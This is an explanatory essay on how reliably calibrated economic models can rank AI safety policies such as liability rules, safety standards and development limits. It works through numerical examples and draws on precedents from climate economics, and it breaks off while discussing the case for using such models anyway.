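# How reliable are calibrated economic models for choosing AI safety policy?

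## What a calibrated policy model does

Economists build mathematical models to compare public policies, including ones no government has tried. Some now model a company that develops powerful AI systems, the harm those systems might do, and how a government could reduce that harm by making the company pay for damage, requiring precautions, or limiting how fast the company develops stronger systems. Such a model needs numbers for quantities like the chance of a catastrophe and the effect of safety research on that chance. Nobody has measured most of these, so modellers take figures from related fields or expert judgement. The dispute is over whether a comparison based on such figures gives a government good reason to prefer one policy to another.

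### The policies

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence (also called fault-based liability), it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Care here means whatever the firm spends to make harm less likely. Li, Faure and Havu (2022) explain in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* that either rule can in principle lead firms to take the right amount of care. But some harm can remain even when everybody is careful. Strict liability makes the firm pay for that harm, which also gives it a reason to limit the risky activity itself, for example by releasing fewer AI systems or restricting their uses. A careful firm has no such reason under negligence, because the victims bear the remaining harm.

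A mandated safety standard applies before any harm occurs. A regulator sets a level of care that firms must meet to operate. Limits on development instead act on the pace of progress. A government could order a pause in training stronger models, reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety research, or cap the hazard, which is the monthly chance of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Gan (2026) models six such rules in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

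Economists usually compare options by their social cost, which is what firms spend on care plus the expected harm. Limits on development also impose a loss on customers, who go without better AI services for a while. Gan reports that loss alongside the remaining risk without converting one into the other, so readers must decide how much service a given cut in risk is worth.

### Running a model by hand

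A structural model derives behaviour from the aims and constraints of the people and firms in it, so a modeller can rerun it under a new rule. Patterns in past data are less reliable for predicting the effects of a new rule because people may change their behaviour in response, an objection economists call the Lucas critique.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Each firm chooses how much to spend on care, x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each additional dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h, which varies from firm to firm. The socially optimal x for each firm is the one that minimizes x + p(x)h.

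Under strict liability, the firm can pay out no more than its assets, y, and victims sue with probability q. It therefore minimises x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller). If q is below one or y is below h, the firm faces less than the full harm and spends too little on care.

In Shavell's model, the regulator knows how harm varies across firms but not how much harm a particular firm would cause, so it must impose one standard on all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that would suit a firm posing the average risk.

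Shavell sets p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so every extra $10 of care cuts the probability of an accident by about 63 percent. He assumes that harm is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000. The best standard is then $86.12 of care per firm, which is more than the $69 the least dangerous firms should spend and less than the $92 the most dangerous should.

In the baseline case, firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90 percent of the time. Under strict liability, Shavell's formulas give an average social cost of about $95 per firm. If the $86.12 standard replaces liability and firms adjust to it, the average is about $96, so liability is slightly better. But the standard is better if firms have only $60,000 in assets and victims sue half the time. The cost under liability then rises to about $99, while the cost under the standard stays at about $96 because the standard's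 effect does not depend on lawsuits.

The large models follow the same sequence with more actors and equations, and often with events that unfold over time. When events unfold over time, the modeller has to specify the policy as a full rule that states what the government will do in each contingency, now and indefinitely, as Kydland (2005) explained in a Nobel lecture. A policy such as "regulate AI more strictly" is too vague to put into a model.

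### Shavell's four factors

In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four factors that determine the choice between liability and regulation. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, and later work on AI liability still largely uses its framework.

The first is knowledge of the risk. If firms understand their own dangers better than a regulator does, that favours liability, which lets them choose how much care to take. Li and colleagues think this is true of AI developers, who have information about their systems that outsiders cannot easily obtain or interpret. But in an extension of Shavell's formal model, the regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not, and a standard can correct their underestimate of it.

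The next factor is a firm's ability to pay. In its discussion of frontier AI, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for a firm that lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. Even a very rich company is judgment-proof against a large enough catastrophe.

Another factor is the chance that victims will sue. They may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or the harm may be spread so thinly that no single person finds a lawsuit worthwhile. AI adds further difficulties, which Li and colleagues attribute to the opacity of the systems and the number of companies that help build and operate each one.

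The last factor, administrative cost, tends to favour liability, because courts act only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors must check firms whether or not anything goes wrong. Shavell left this factor out of the formal model, but it could change the result of the numerical example. In the case where the standard does better, its advantage is a little over $3 per firm, so liability would again be the better policy if checking a firm's compliance cost $4.

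### Calibration and estimation

Shavell picked numbers to illustrate a point, but a modeller who wants to advise a government needs a basis for choosing them. There are two broad methods. In statistical estimation, the modeller finds the parameter values that best fit a dataset, with a margin of error for each. In calibration, the modeller sets the values using outside studies, a few facts the model should reproduce, or judgement.

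Kydland and Prescott, whose 1982 model of the business cycle made calibration common in macroeconomics, give the classic defence of it in *The Computational Experiment* (1994). They compare a model to a thermometer. The maker marks the mercury's level in icy water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then trusts the thermometer in between. The modeller likewise adjusts a model until it gives roughly the right answers to questions whose answers are already known, then uses it to answer a new one. They argue that every model is an abstraction and therefore false, and that one can judge it only against the question it is meant to answer. They do not think a close fit to all the data is the right goal.

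They asked how much the American economy would have fluctuated after the Second World War if changes in technology had been the only source of disturbance. They set the parameters to match long-run averages, such as the ratio of capital to output and the share of time people spend at work. The model economy's output had 55 percent of the variance of actual output. A variant in which past leisure affects present wellbeing raised the figure to nearly 70 percent and fitted the data better, but they kept the lower figure because they thought the theory behind it was better established. In later versions, which let the number of workers vary, the figure was about 90 percent if moving people in and out of work cost nothing and 70 percent if it was costly. Technology was a major source of fluctuations in every version, but the size of its contribution varied widely across defensible modelling choices.

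The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published the essay in 1996 and placed a critique directly after it. Hansen and Heckman (1996), in *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration*, doubted that studies of households and firms gave calibrators a "ready supply" of estimates. They wanted modellers to report routinely how uncertain each parameter was and how far the results depended on the model's specification.

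Even where estimates exist, the studies that supply them often rest on assumptions about the economic environment that contradict the model using them, as Heckman (1999) argues in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*. Heckman (2023), in *Styles of Empirical Research*, describes the habit of borrowing estimates as going "to the shelf for the estimates". Suppose someone used an estimate from research on car drivers to model how strongly AI companies would respond to liability. The drivers carry insurance, the police can usually identify them after a crash, and their worst accident is modest by comparison. The estimate would not describe the response of a company that might cause a catastrophe far beyond its assets.

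Estimation is not a safe alternative to calibration. Heckman concedes that economic data have yielded few stable structural parameters and that many economists do not find the estimates credible. With calibration, readers can at least see where the numbers come from, and a modeller can vary them one at a time to find out which ones affect the results most. Hansen and Heckman thought calibration was most useful for this, as a guide to what researchers should measure.

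The two sides also disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Kydland and Prescott accept that different plausible values of a parameter sometimes give very different answers. When that happens, they write, someone must measure the parameter more accurately before theory can supply an answer that deserves confidence. This was a caveat for models of business cycles, but it is the normal condition for models of AI catastrophe. A thermometer can be calibrated in icy water because we already know what it should read there, whereas there has been no past loss of control over advanced AI for a modeller to reproduce first.

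### What an AI safety model needs

| Quantity | Role in the model | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Drives progress in AI and limits how much research a company can do | Yes, at least roughly |
| Revenue, spending and assets | Show what a rule would cost and how much damage a firm could pay for | Largely |
| Chance of catastrophe | Sets the size of the problem | No |
| Size of catastrophe | Sets the harm to weigh against the cost of prevention | No |
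| Effect of care | Says how far a firm's precautions reduce the chance of harm | No |
| Safety productivity | Says how far a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard | No |
| Chance of being held liable | Sets how much of the harm a firm expects to pay for | No |

The observed rows are less reliable than they look. Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing power, and Gan cites a finding that the amount used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. The share that goes to safety is harder to estimate because it depends on how someone classifies the work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably might count as safety research or as product development.

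Gan states that nobody has measured safety productivity, one of the unobserved rows, in units of hazard. The paper's numerical scenario therefore relies on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. In the group's worked example, a full-speed passage from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Spread evenly, that is a hazard of nearly 8 percent a month. This estimate is a considered opinion, with no series of past catastrophes to check it against.

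The chance of being held liable for harm caused by AI is hard to estimate, even with court records, because a victim has to prove that the system made an error, to the standard a court applies. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and human oversight of AI, needs the probability that a victim can prove this, but finds no benchmark or certified procedure that would provide it. European law has recently made proof easier for victims in technically complex cases, but nobody knows by how many percentage points this raises the probability.

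More data would help estimate some of these quantities. For others, even unlimited data of the kind available might not determine a single value. Economists call this an identification problem.

### Direction, ranking and amount

A model can support three sorts of claim, and they need different amounts of knowledge. Shavell's example contains all of them.

Liability induces less care when firms have fewer assets to lose or victims sue less often. This claim is about the direction of an effect, and it follows from the structure of the model with hardly any numbers. Shavell also proves that, for any given level of assets, regulation is better than liability when the chance of suit is below some threshold, but the proof does not give a value for that threshold.

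To rank two policies by social cost, one has to know whether the true chance of suit is above or below the break-even point. With assets of $80,000 and Shavell's other numbers, that point is about 62 percent. Someone who knows only that the true chance is between 70 and 95 percent can still rank the policies, because liability has the lower social cost across the whole range. A range of 50 to 90 percent is too wide to rank them because it includes the break-even point.

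Estimating how much better one option is than another takes much more precise information than ranking them. Across that same range of 70 to 95 percent, the advantage of liability over the standard more than doubles, from roughly $0.60 to $1.45 per firm, while the ranking stays the same. The ranking is enough for a government that only has to choose between the two policies, but a government deciding how much insurance to require of AI companies, or how many months of delay to accept, needs an amount.

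A poorly measured parameter therefore undermines a model's ranking only if the order changes somewhere within that parameter's plausible range. In Shavell's example, two parameters were uncertain and the formula for accidents was given. A model of AI catastrophe has several uncertain parameters, some by a factor of ten or more, and the formula linking care to harm is itself a guess.

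## What theory alone says about AI liability and regulation

Shavell proved, without numerical estimates, that regulation works better than liability when the chance of a lawsuit is below some threshold. Economists have since compared AI policies in the same way. Such proofs don't require an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but they do rest on assumptions about firms, harm and learning, and models that differ in one of these assumptions sometimes lead to opposite recommendations.

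### Learning by waiting or by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a potentially dangerous new technology. In their model, the old technology is safe, but the new one improves faster. If the new one is dangerous, a disaster will happen at an unknown date, after which every sector using it suffers damage and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. For example, if the chance starts at 50 percent and a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year, the chance falls to about 27 percent after ten years without a disaster.

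The best policy in this model is gradual adoption, starting in the sectors where damage would be smallest and spreading to the others at an increasing pace.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that society should adopt the technology more slowly if it improves faster. They assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, so a sector stuck with it after a disaster suffers growing losses. In the *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume a fixed amount of damage instead, and the result reverses. When they raise the technology's growth rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, the best policy is to adopt it sooner. They think the dangers of AI more naturally grow with the capability of the models. That seems right for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but it is a judgement, and faster progress justifies slower adoption in the model only if that judgement is correct.

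Whether adoption speeds up over time also depends on how sectors differ. If they differ in how much they gain from the technology but not in how much damage they would suffer, adoption can start fast and then slow down. A tax on use that is the same for every sector produces the best pattern of adoption only if the sectors that would do the most damage to society are also the ones where firms themselves have the most to lose. A temporary ban covering only the most dangerous sectors can still be better than no regulation.

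*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Joshua Gans, 2024) assumes that people learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. Two technologies compete, and each may be harmful. If every sector uses one of them for a period and no harm appears, society knows it is safe. If only half the sectors use it and no harm appears, an initial 40 percent chance that it is harmful falls to 25 percent. If nobody uses it, the chance stays at 40 percent, so a government that bans a technology learns nothing about it.

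Liability avoids this problem because firms can keep using the technology if they expect its benefits to exceed the damages they might owe. Liability also leads them to consider possible harm before anyone knows whether it exists. Gans concludes that liability and similar instruments outperform advance restrictions "in many scenarios".

Gans wrote "most scenarios" in the first version of the paper, from July 2024. The January 2025 revision also has narrower baseline assumptions. The chance of harm is at most one half, and the harm cancels the benefit of between one and two steps of technical progress. A harmful technology is therefore not worth using after one step, but it is after two. This gives society a reason to put more researchers on the leading technology, since enough progress would make it worth using even if it turned out to be harmful. That reason disappears if no amount of progress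 could offset the harm.

The two models therefore differ on what a delay achieves. The case for waiting is stronger if people can learn about the dangers of AI without using it widely, perhaps from laboratory tests, while Gans's argument against bans is stronger if the dangers only show up in use. In both models, society survives the harm and can then act on what it has learned, so neither fits a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to change the policy.

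### Who should pay for mistakes

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares making an AI developer liable with making the user liable. The user is an expert, such as a doctor deciding whether to operate. The AI system's recommendation is correct unless the system hallucinates, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can check for hallucinations at a cost. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but the doctor cannot see how much.

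If the doctor is liable, they have the right incentives when deciding when to use the AI system and when to check it, but the developer has no reason to improve it. Making the developer liable leads it to invest in improving the system, but gives the doctor less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the doctor liable is better only if it leads to checking that is critical and would not happen otherwise.

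Checking matters less as the technology becomes more reliable. If one operation in five would harm the patient and the system is reliable half the time, a recommendation to operate still leaves a nearly 8 percent chance of harm. At 90 percent reliability, the chance is about 1.3 percent, and checking may no longer be worthwhile. Once the technology is accurate enough, making the developer liable is the better rule. A government that correctly ranked the two rules for one generation of AI systems could therefore have the wrong rule for the next. Better technology can even make matters worse for a while, because doctors may stop checking too soon.

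This argument depends on the developer's spending being hidden. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider whose customers agree on a fee after it has invested in safety. If the government moves part of the existing liability from the customers to the provider, safety does not change. The provider charges a higher fee, and the customers accept it because they now owe less in damages.

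The best liability rule also depends on what a court can see. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) considers an AI system that acts as the doctor. Liability for the system's errors works well if the medical record separates those errors from the patient's failure to follow instructions and from the natural course of the disease. If the record is too coarse for that, the damages that give the AI side an incentive to avoid errors also insure patients against their own carelessness. Depending on the record, the best rule can range from no liability to strict liability.

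### Harm too large to pay for

A company that could never pay for an extreme disaster may still respond to higher liability for ordinary accidents. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua model a company that sells products such as self-driving vehicles and chooses how autonomous to make them. They find that making the company pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy and raise welfare, even if the company then does less research.

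A well-designed liability rule can achieve the best outcome if research reduces AI's risks in general, but not if the company can aim its research at extreme risk alone, presumably because that research saves it little in damages for ordinary accidents. In the abstract of a later version, Chen and co-authors add that regulation limiting extreme risk can do better than liability in the second case. Much research on keeping control of advanced AI seems to fit that case, since it is meant to prevent disasters and may do little about everyday errors.

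A government could also require companies to buy insurance. This increases the amount they can pay, but an insured company has less reason to be careful. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring and other efforts to prevent losses avert more harm than the company's reduced care causes. According to the article, this is most likely for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers, where market pressure does little to make companies careful.

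### Races between companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, companies can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

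Racing can still make sense for an individual company. If it drops out, it gives up its chance at the prize, and a rival may cause the catastrophe anyway. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) applies a race model to countries to explain why the United States and China are accelerating AI investment even though both acknowledge that this could end in catastrophe.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. But whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A cap on each company's computing power would therefore reduce this risk in some markets and increase it in others. A government considering a cap would need to know which kind of market it has, and that depends partly on the chance of doom.

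### Why a weak safety standard backfires in one model only

Many AI products are made by two companies, a provider that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it to a field such as medicine or law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard for the specialist can make the final product less safe. Tsoy models a similar supply chain and finds no such effect.

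In the simplest version of Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider brings the product up to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it further. Revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and the companies agree on how to split the revenue before either invests. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

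If revenue is split evenly and all other constants are set to 1, the specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because adding any more would cost more than it earns. This amount doesn't depend on what the provider has done. The provider also adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.50.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to bring the product to a safety level of at least 0.49, and the even split stays in place. The provider can then stop investing, and the specialist must add the full 0.49 itself. This leaves the specialist a profit of only about 0.005, which is still better than leaving the market. The provider's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

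Safety falls further under some weaker standards. With the same even split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety to the level of the standard, so the lowest of them cuts safety by a quarter. Below 0.375, the standard has no effect because the provider would lose too much revenue by stopping. If the provider receives a fifth of the revenue, the harmful range shrinks to 0.45–0.50.

Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form has some weak standard that backfires, provided both companies receive part of the revenue. They also solve nearly 50,000 versions of a richer game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Standards again backfired when they were slightly below the unregulated level of safety and applied mainly to the specialist.

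Tsoy says the two papers differ because Laufer and colleagues assume quadratic costs and don't directly model competition and bargaining. One can check these explanations separately.

The cost function matters. In Tsoy's model, competing specialists improve safety by collecting training data. Every data point costs the same, but each one prevents fewer accidents than the one before, so a specialist aims for a fixed total level of safety. If the provider does less, the specialist makes up the whole difference, even without regulation. A standard below that level therefore gives the provider no new opportunity to shift safety work to the specialist.

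Tsoy shows that the exact relation between data and accidents doesn't matter as long as the benefits of more data diminish. The assumption that each data point costs the same matters more. If the cost rose, a specialist would make up only part of the difference without a standard. A standard could force it to make up more, which would again give a provider with a fixed share of revenue a reason to cut back. Even with constant costs, the protection works only if the specialists do some of the safety work.

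The timing of the bargain is a more general explanation. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after investing, and the fee depends on what each specialist gains from the AI model after paying for its own safety work. A provider that invests less leaves the specialists with higher safety costs, so it receives a lower fee.

This timing would also prevent backfiring in Laufer and colleagues' model, if the companies settled on a flat fee after the provider had invested. A standard that the product would meet anyway does not change the companies' joint gain at the provider's original level of investment, and cannot increase it at any other level. The provider receives a fixed fraction of that gain, so its original choice is still the best one. The argument holds for both constant and quadratic costs.

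Tsoy's result holds for every degree of competition the model allows, so competition is not needed to explain it. The number of specialists and the similarity of their products affect how much safety each specialist wants, but not its willingness to make up any shortfall.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The comparison is therefore more useful for rules about errors such as bad medical advice than for rules about losing control of an AI system.

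### Facts that decide a ranking

Theory can give a government a ranking of policies that holds under a certain condition, and sometimes that condition is much easier to investigate than the chance of catastrophe. To find out whether a weak standard for specialists might backfire, a regulator could read contracts between AI providers and their customers to see when the fees are set. It could also ask whether customers can inspect a provider's safety work, which matters for deciding whom to hold liable. Other conditions are much harder to check, such as whether the damage from future AI systems will grow with their capability.

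A government can sometimes rank two options without knowing which model is right. In Laufer and colleagues' model, standards for both companies, set slightly above the level each would choose anyway, raise safety and both companies' profits. In the example with an even split, requiring 0.5 from the provider and 1 for the finished product doubles safety and raises each company's profit from about 0.19 to 0.25. The companies could not achieve this with an informal agreement, because once the provider had invested, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had promised. In Tsoy's model, neither a standard for the provider nor one for the specialists reduces total investment in safety. Moderate standards for both companies are therefore at least as good for safety as a weak standard for specialists alone under either model.

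The standards must require more than the companies would do without regulation, but in both models companies leave the market if the standards are too strict. As with Shavell's threshold, a regulator would have to estimate both limits from data.

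## When the data cannot rank the options

Even a large dataset may not be enough to estimate such limits, because many different parameter values may fit it equally well. This is called the identification problem. If two people always step on a scale together, their separate weights are not identified, however often they repeat the weighing. But a reading of 150 kilograms still rules out the possibility that either person weighs 160. The values that fit the data equally well make up the identified set.

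More data of the same kind can narrow an estimate to the identified set, but no further. If two policies rank differently at different points in that set, ranking them requires an assumption or a different kind of data.

### One fact, opposite recommendations

In this example, an AI company spends $1 billion a year on care. An accident would cause $1,000 billion of harm, but the company expects to pay only $10 billion of that under current law because victims would struggle to prove their case. Later amounts in the example are in billions of dollars.

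Suppose the chance of an accident in a given year is p₀ × e^(−kx), where x is spending on care in billions, p₀ is the chance with no spending on care, and k is how effective care is. Each extra billion cuts the chance of an accident by 39 percent if k is 0.5 and by 86 percent if k is 2.

The company minimises its spending plus its expected liability, x + 10 × p₀ × e^(−kx). It stops spending more on care when the last dollar reduces expected liability by one dollar, so 10 × k × p₀ × e^(−kx) = 1. We observe that it stops at x = 1, so p₀ = e^k/(10k).

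That is one equation with two unknowns, so any k from about 0.11 to 3.58 fits the observed spending exactly if p₀ takes the matching value. Outside that range, p₀, which is a probability, would have to be above 1. The company may be spending little because a little care makes its systems quite safe, or because care achieves so little that more of it isn't worth buying, and its accounts would look the same either way.

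Suppose the government is considering two reforms. The first is an effective strict liability rule, under which the company would lose all its assets, worth 100, if an accident happened. The second would keep the present liability but require the company to spend 4 on care.

Under strict liability, the company has ten times as much to lose, so it spends enough on care to make an accident one-tenth as likely. That care costs 1 + (ln 10)/k. Adding the remaining expected harm gives a social cost of 1 + (ln 10 + 10)/k, compared with 4 + 100e^(−3k)/k under the mandate.

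| k | Yearly chance of an accident today | Care under strict liability | Social cost of strict liability | Social cost of the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 5.6 | 25.6 | 48.6 |
| 1 | 10% | 3.3 | 13.3 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 5% | 2.2 | 7.2 | 4.1 |

Strict liability is much better if k is 0.5, and the mandate is better if k is 1 or 2. The order reverses at a k of about 0.77, where strict liability would lead the company to spend exactly 4 on care, so the two policies have the same effect. If care is less effective than that, the company has to spend more than 4 to make an accident ten times less likely, and strict liability achieves more than the mandate. If care is more effective, the company spends less than 4 under strict liability.

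Two modellers could therefore calibrate the same model to match the same fact exactly and give the government opposite advice. Even knowing p₀ might not show which policy is better, because a p₀ of 33 percent fits the company's spending if k is 0.5, but also if k is about 1.76, where the mandate is better.

### What further data would add

The accident record is the obvious evidence to check. A year without an accident has a probability of 0.80 if k is 0.5, 0.90 if k is 1, and 0.95 if k is 2. Someone who initially thought the three values equally likely would give them probabilities of 30, 34 and 36 percent after one such year, which is only a small change.

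It would take about 25 years without an accident for the record to favour a k of 1 over a k of 0.5 by 20 to 1. In principle, k is identified once we count accidents as well as spending, because an endless record would reveal the true chance of an accident and therefore k. But the record is only useful if the technology and the company's care stay the same for decades, and nobody expects that of AI. An accident would be more informative, raising the probability that k is 0.5 from 33 to 57 percent, but it would cost $1,000 billion.

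We would learn more, and sooner, from a modest change in the law. If the company's expected liability doubled from 10 to 20, it would spend 1.4 more on care if k is 0.5, but only 0.35 more if k is 2. A regulator with access to the company's accounts could see the difference within a year or two.

Even this depends on the formula for accidents. Suppose the company responds by raising its spending from 1 to 1.6. With the formula above, k must be about 1.16, so strict liability would bring care to only 3.0, and the mandate is better, at a social cost of 6.7 against 11.6. But the same response also fits a formula in which the chance of an accident is 0.21 × x^(−0.47), so that each extra dollar of care cuts the risk by a smaller percentage than the one before. Under that formula, strict liability would bring care to 4.8 and be the better policy, with a social cost of 105 against 113. The data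 cover liabilities of 10 and 20, but the policy question is about a liability of 100, so the ranking depends on which formula is used to extrapolate.

All of these calculations also assume that the company knows how effective its precautions are. If it is wrong, its spending reflects its mistaken beliefs, and a model that treats those beliefs as facts will contain the same error.

### Larger models

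Experience in macroeconomics suggests that a bigger model, fitted to more facts, may not escape the problem. In *Back to Square One*, Canova and Sala (2009) studied the kind of model that central banks use to analyse interest rates and inflation. Economists often estimate such a model by choosing parameter values that make its responses to a shock, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates, match the responses in real data. Canova and Sala found that quite different parameter values could produce almost the same responses. This usually happened because of how the parameters combine inside the model, so a longer run of the same data would do little to fix it.

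A common remedy is to fix the parameters that are hard to estimate at conventional values and estimate the rest. If the conventional values are wrong, this can distort the other estimates. Modellers of AI policy do something similar when they take a number from expert judgement and adjust the rest of the model around it.

Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) offer a partial remedy in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments*. They calculate how much each estimate would change if any one of the facts used to fit the model were slightly different. A reader who distrusts one of those facts can then see how much the estimates depend on it.

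If experts in the example above put the present yearly chance of an accident at 10 percent, the implied k is 1 and the modeller recommends the mandate. An estimate of 11 percent would lower k by about 0.1, and one above 13 percent would change the recommendation. Few experts would claim to know the chance of an AI accident to within three percentage points. A government would learn more from a report of this sensitivity than from the two social costs given to one decimal place.

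The measure works only for small changes. Extrapolating in a straight line from the slope at 10 percent would put the reversal at 12.3 percent instead of 13. The measure also assumes that the data can determine the model's parameters, at least locally, so it doesn't help when the data can't.

### The precedent in climate economics

Climate economists have been calibrating models of a possible catastrophe for more than thirty years. In their integrated assessment models, emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide, which raises temperatures, which reduces economic output. The models' main output is the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one additional ton of carbon dioxide. The US government used three of these models to set a central value of $21 a ton in 2010, which it later raised to $33.

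Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, concludes that we can learn "very little" from economic models of climate change. In the two best-known studies at the time, William Nordhaus found a social cost of carbon of about $20 or less, which implied modest cuts in emissions, while Nicholas Stern found more than $200, which implied drastic ones. Pindyck argues that if they had swapped inputs, each would have reached a figure like the other's.

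One of those inputs was the discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, Nordhaus's choices imply a discount rate of about 5.5 percent a year, and Stern's imply about 2 percent. A $100 loss a century from now counts as 47 cents today at the higher rate and almost $14 at the lower one. More data would not end this disagreement, because part of it is about how much the welfare of future generations should count.

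The other major weakness was the damage function, the formula linking temperature to lost output. Pindyck calls the damage functions in most of the models "completely made up". Nordhaus's model multiplies output by 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²), where T is the rise in temperature and the two π's are constants. Modellers typically choose constants that make output fall by at most a few percent at 3 or 4°C of warming. Pindyck points out that Nordhaus supported this choice with a figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had taken it from a survey of such models.

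The choice of formula matters most where there is the least evidence. Pindyck's follow-up, *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), replaces the square of the temperature with its cube. Suppose we drop the π₁ term and set the other constant so that both versions give a 2 percent loss at 3°C. At 2°C, the loss is then 0.9 percent with the square and 0.6 percent with the cube, a difference nobody could detect in economic data. At 7°C, the losses are 10 and 21 percent. The two accident formulas likewise gave similar results for small changes in liability but different results for a large one.

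"Completely made up" is too harsh a description of the damage function for moderate warming. According to a Cato Institute article, Nordhaus and colleagues built the function by adding up damage estimates for particular sectors and regions, although they did not estimate it directly from historical data on temperature and output. Pindyck also accepts that economists have learned a good deal from studying how weather affects farming and mortality. But those studies cover short periods and small temperature changes, so they can't show what happens in the decades after a rise of 5°C. The case for drastic emissions cuts depends largely on such outcomes.

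### Putting probabilities on the unknowns

Many modellers respond by running a model thousands of times, each time drawing its parameters at random from a probability distribution. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces an average with a range around it, which looks like a proper account of the uncertainty.

Pindyck objects that nobody knows the right distribution either. In earlier work, he adjusted three plausible distributions for future warming to have the same mean and variance, yet they implied very different amounts that society should be willing to pay to avoid the warming. If the formula is a guess too, the simulation only averages over the modeller's guesses.

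The same thing happens in the AI example. If the government thinks k is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2, the average social cost is 15.4 under strict liability and 20.6 under the mandate, so liability appears better. With probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 percent, the averages are 13.3 and 15.0, and liability still appears better. With 10, 45 and 45 percent, they are 11.8 and 10.8, which favors the mandate. The company's spending is equally consistent with all three sets of beliefs. A simulation is still useful for finding out which policy each set favors, but the government has to get its beliefs about k from somewhere else.

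### Catastrophes with no clear upper limit

The choice of distribution has its most extreme effect in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009). A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of outcomes falls only slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman shows that uncertainty about a model's structural parameters fattens the tail, and that learning from data does not remove this effect. A limited record contains few or no extreme events, so it can't rule out parameter values that would make such events fairly common.

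Climate physics shows how this can happen. Warming sets off feedbacks, such as the loss of reflective ice, that cause more warming. Pindyck gives the standard formula, which divides the warming without feedbacks by 1 − f, where f is the total strength of the feedbacks. Feedbacks multiply the original warming by about 3.3 if f is 0.7, by 5 if f is 0.8, and by 10 if f is 0.9. Modest uncertainty about f therefore means that very high temperatures remain possible.

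Weitzman's "dismal theorem" describes how cost-benefit analysis can fail when the probability of disasters doesn't fall fast enough to offset their growing severity. If each possible disaster in a series is twice as bad as the last and half as likely, each adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as we include worse disasters. If every policy leaves an infinite expected loss, we can't rank the policies by comparing expected losses.

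But suppose that each disaster is twice as bad as the last and only a quarter as likely. The tail is still fat, yet the expected loss is finite. Weitzman's critics make roughly this point. Nordhaus had made his own models the standard tools for the kind of analysis that the theorem threatens. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepts that the choice of distribution is important but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He explains in a later draft (2010) that these conditions concern how averse people are to risk as well as the shape of the tail. Pindyck, a critic of Nordhaus's models, had also shown that a fat tail does not by itself justify paying a great deal to cut emissions.

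The critics seem right that infinite expected losses are a special case, and Weitzman (2011) says the technicalities matter far less than the basic ideas. But calibration still faces a serious problem. To get a finite answer, the modeller has to limit how bad a catastrophe can be or how much people would give up to avoid it, and the answer may depend mainly on that limit. In a model of AI catastrophe, the limit might be a monetary value for human extinction, and there is no market or historical record from which to estimate one.

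### The case for using the models anyway

Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, reply to Pindyck from the point of view of a government agency. US agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, so they need a number for the damage from carbon dioxide. An agency that declines to choose a number is in effect using zero, which is certainly wrong.

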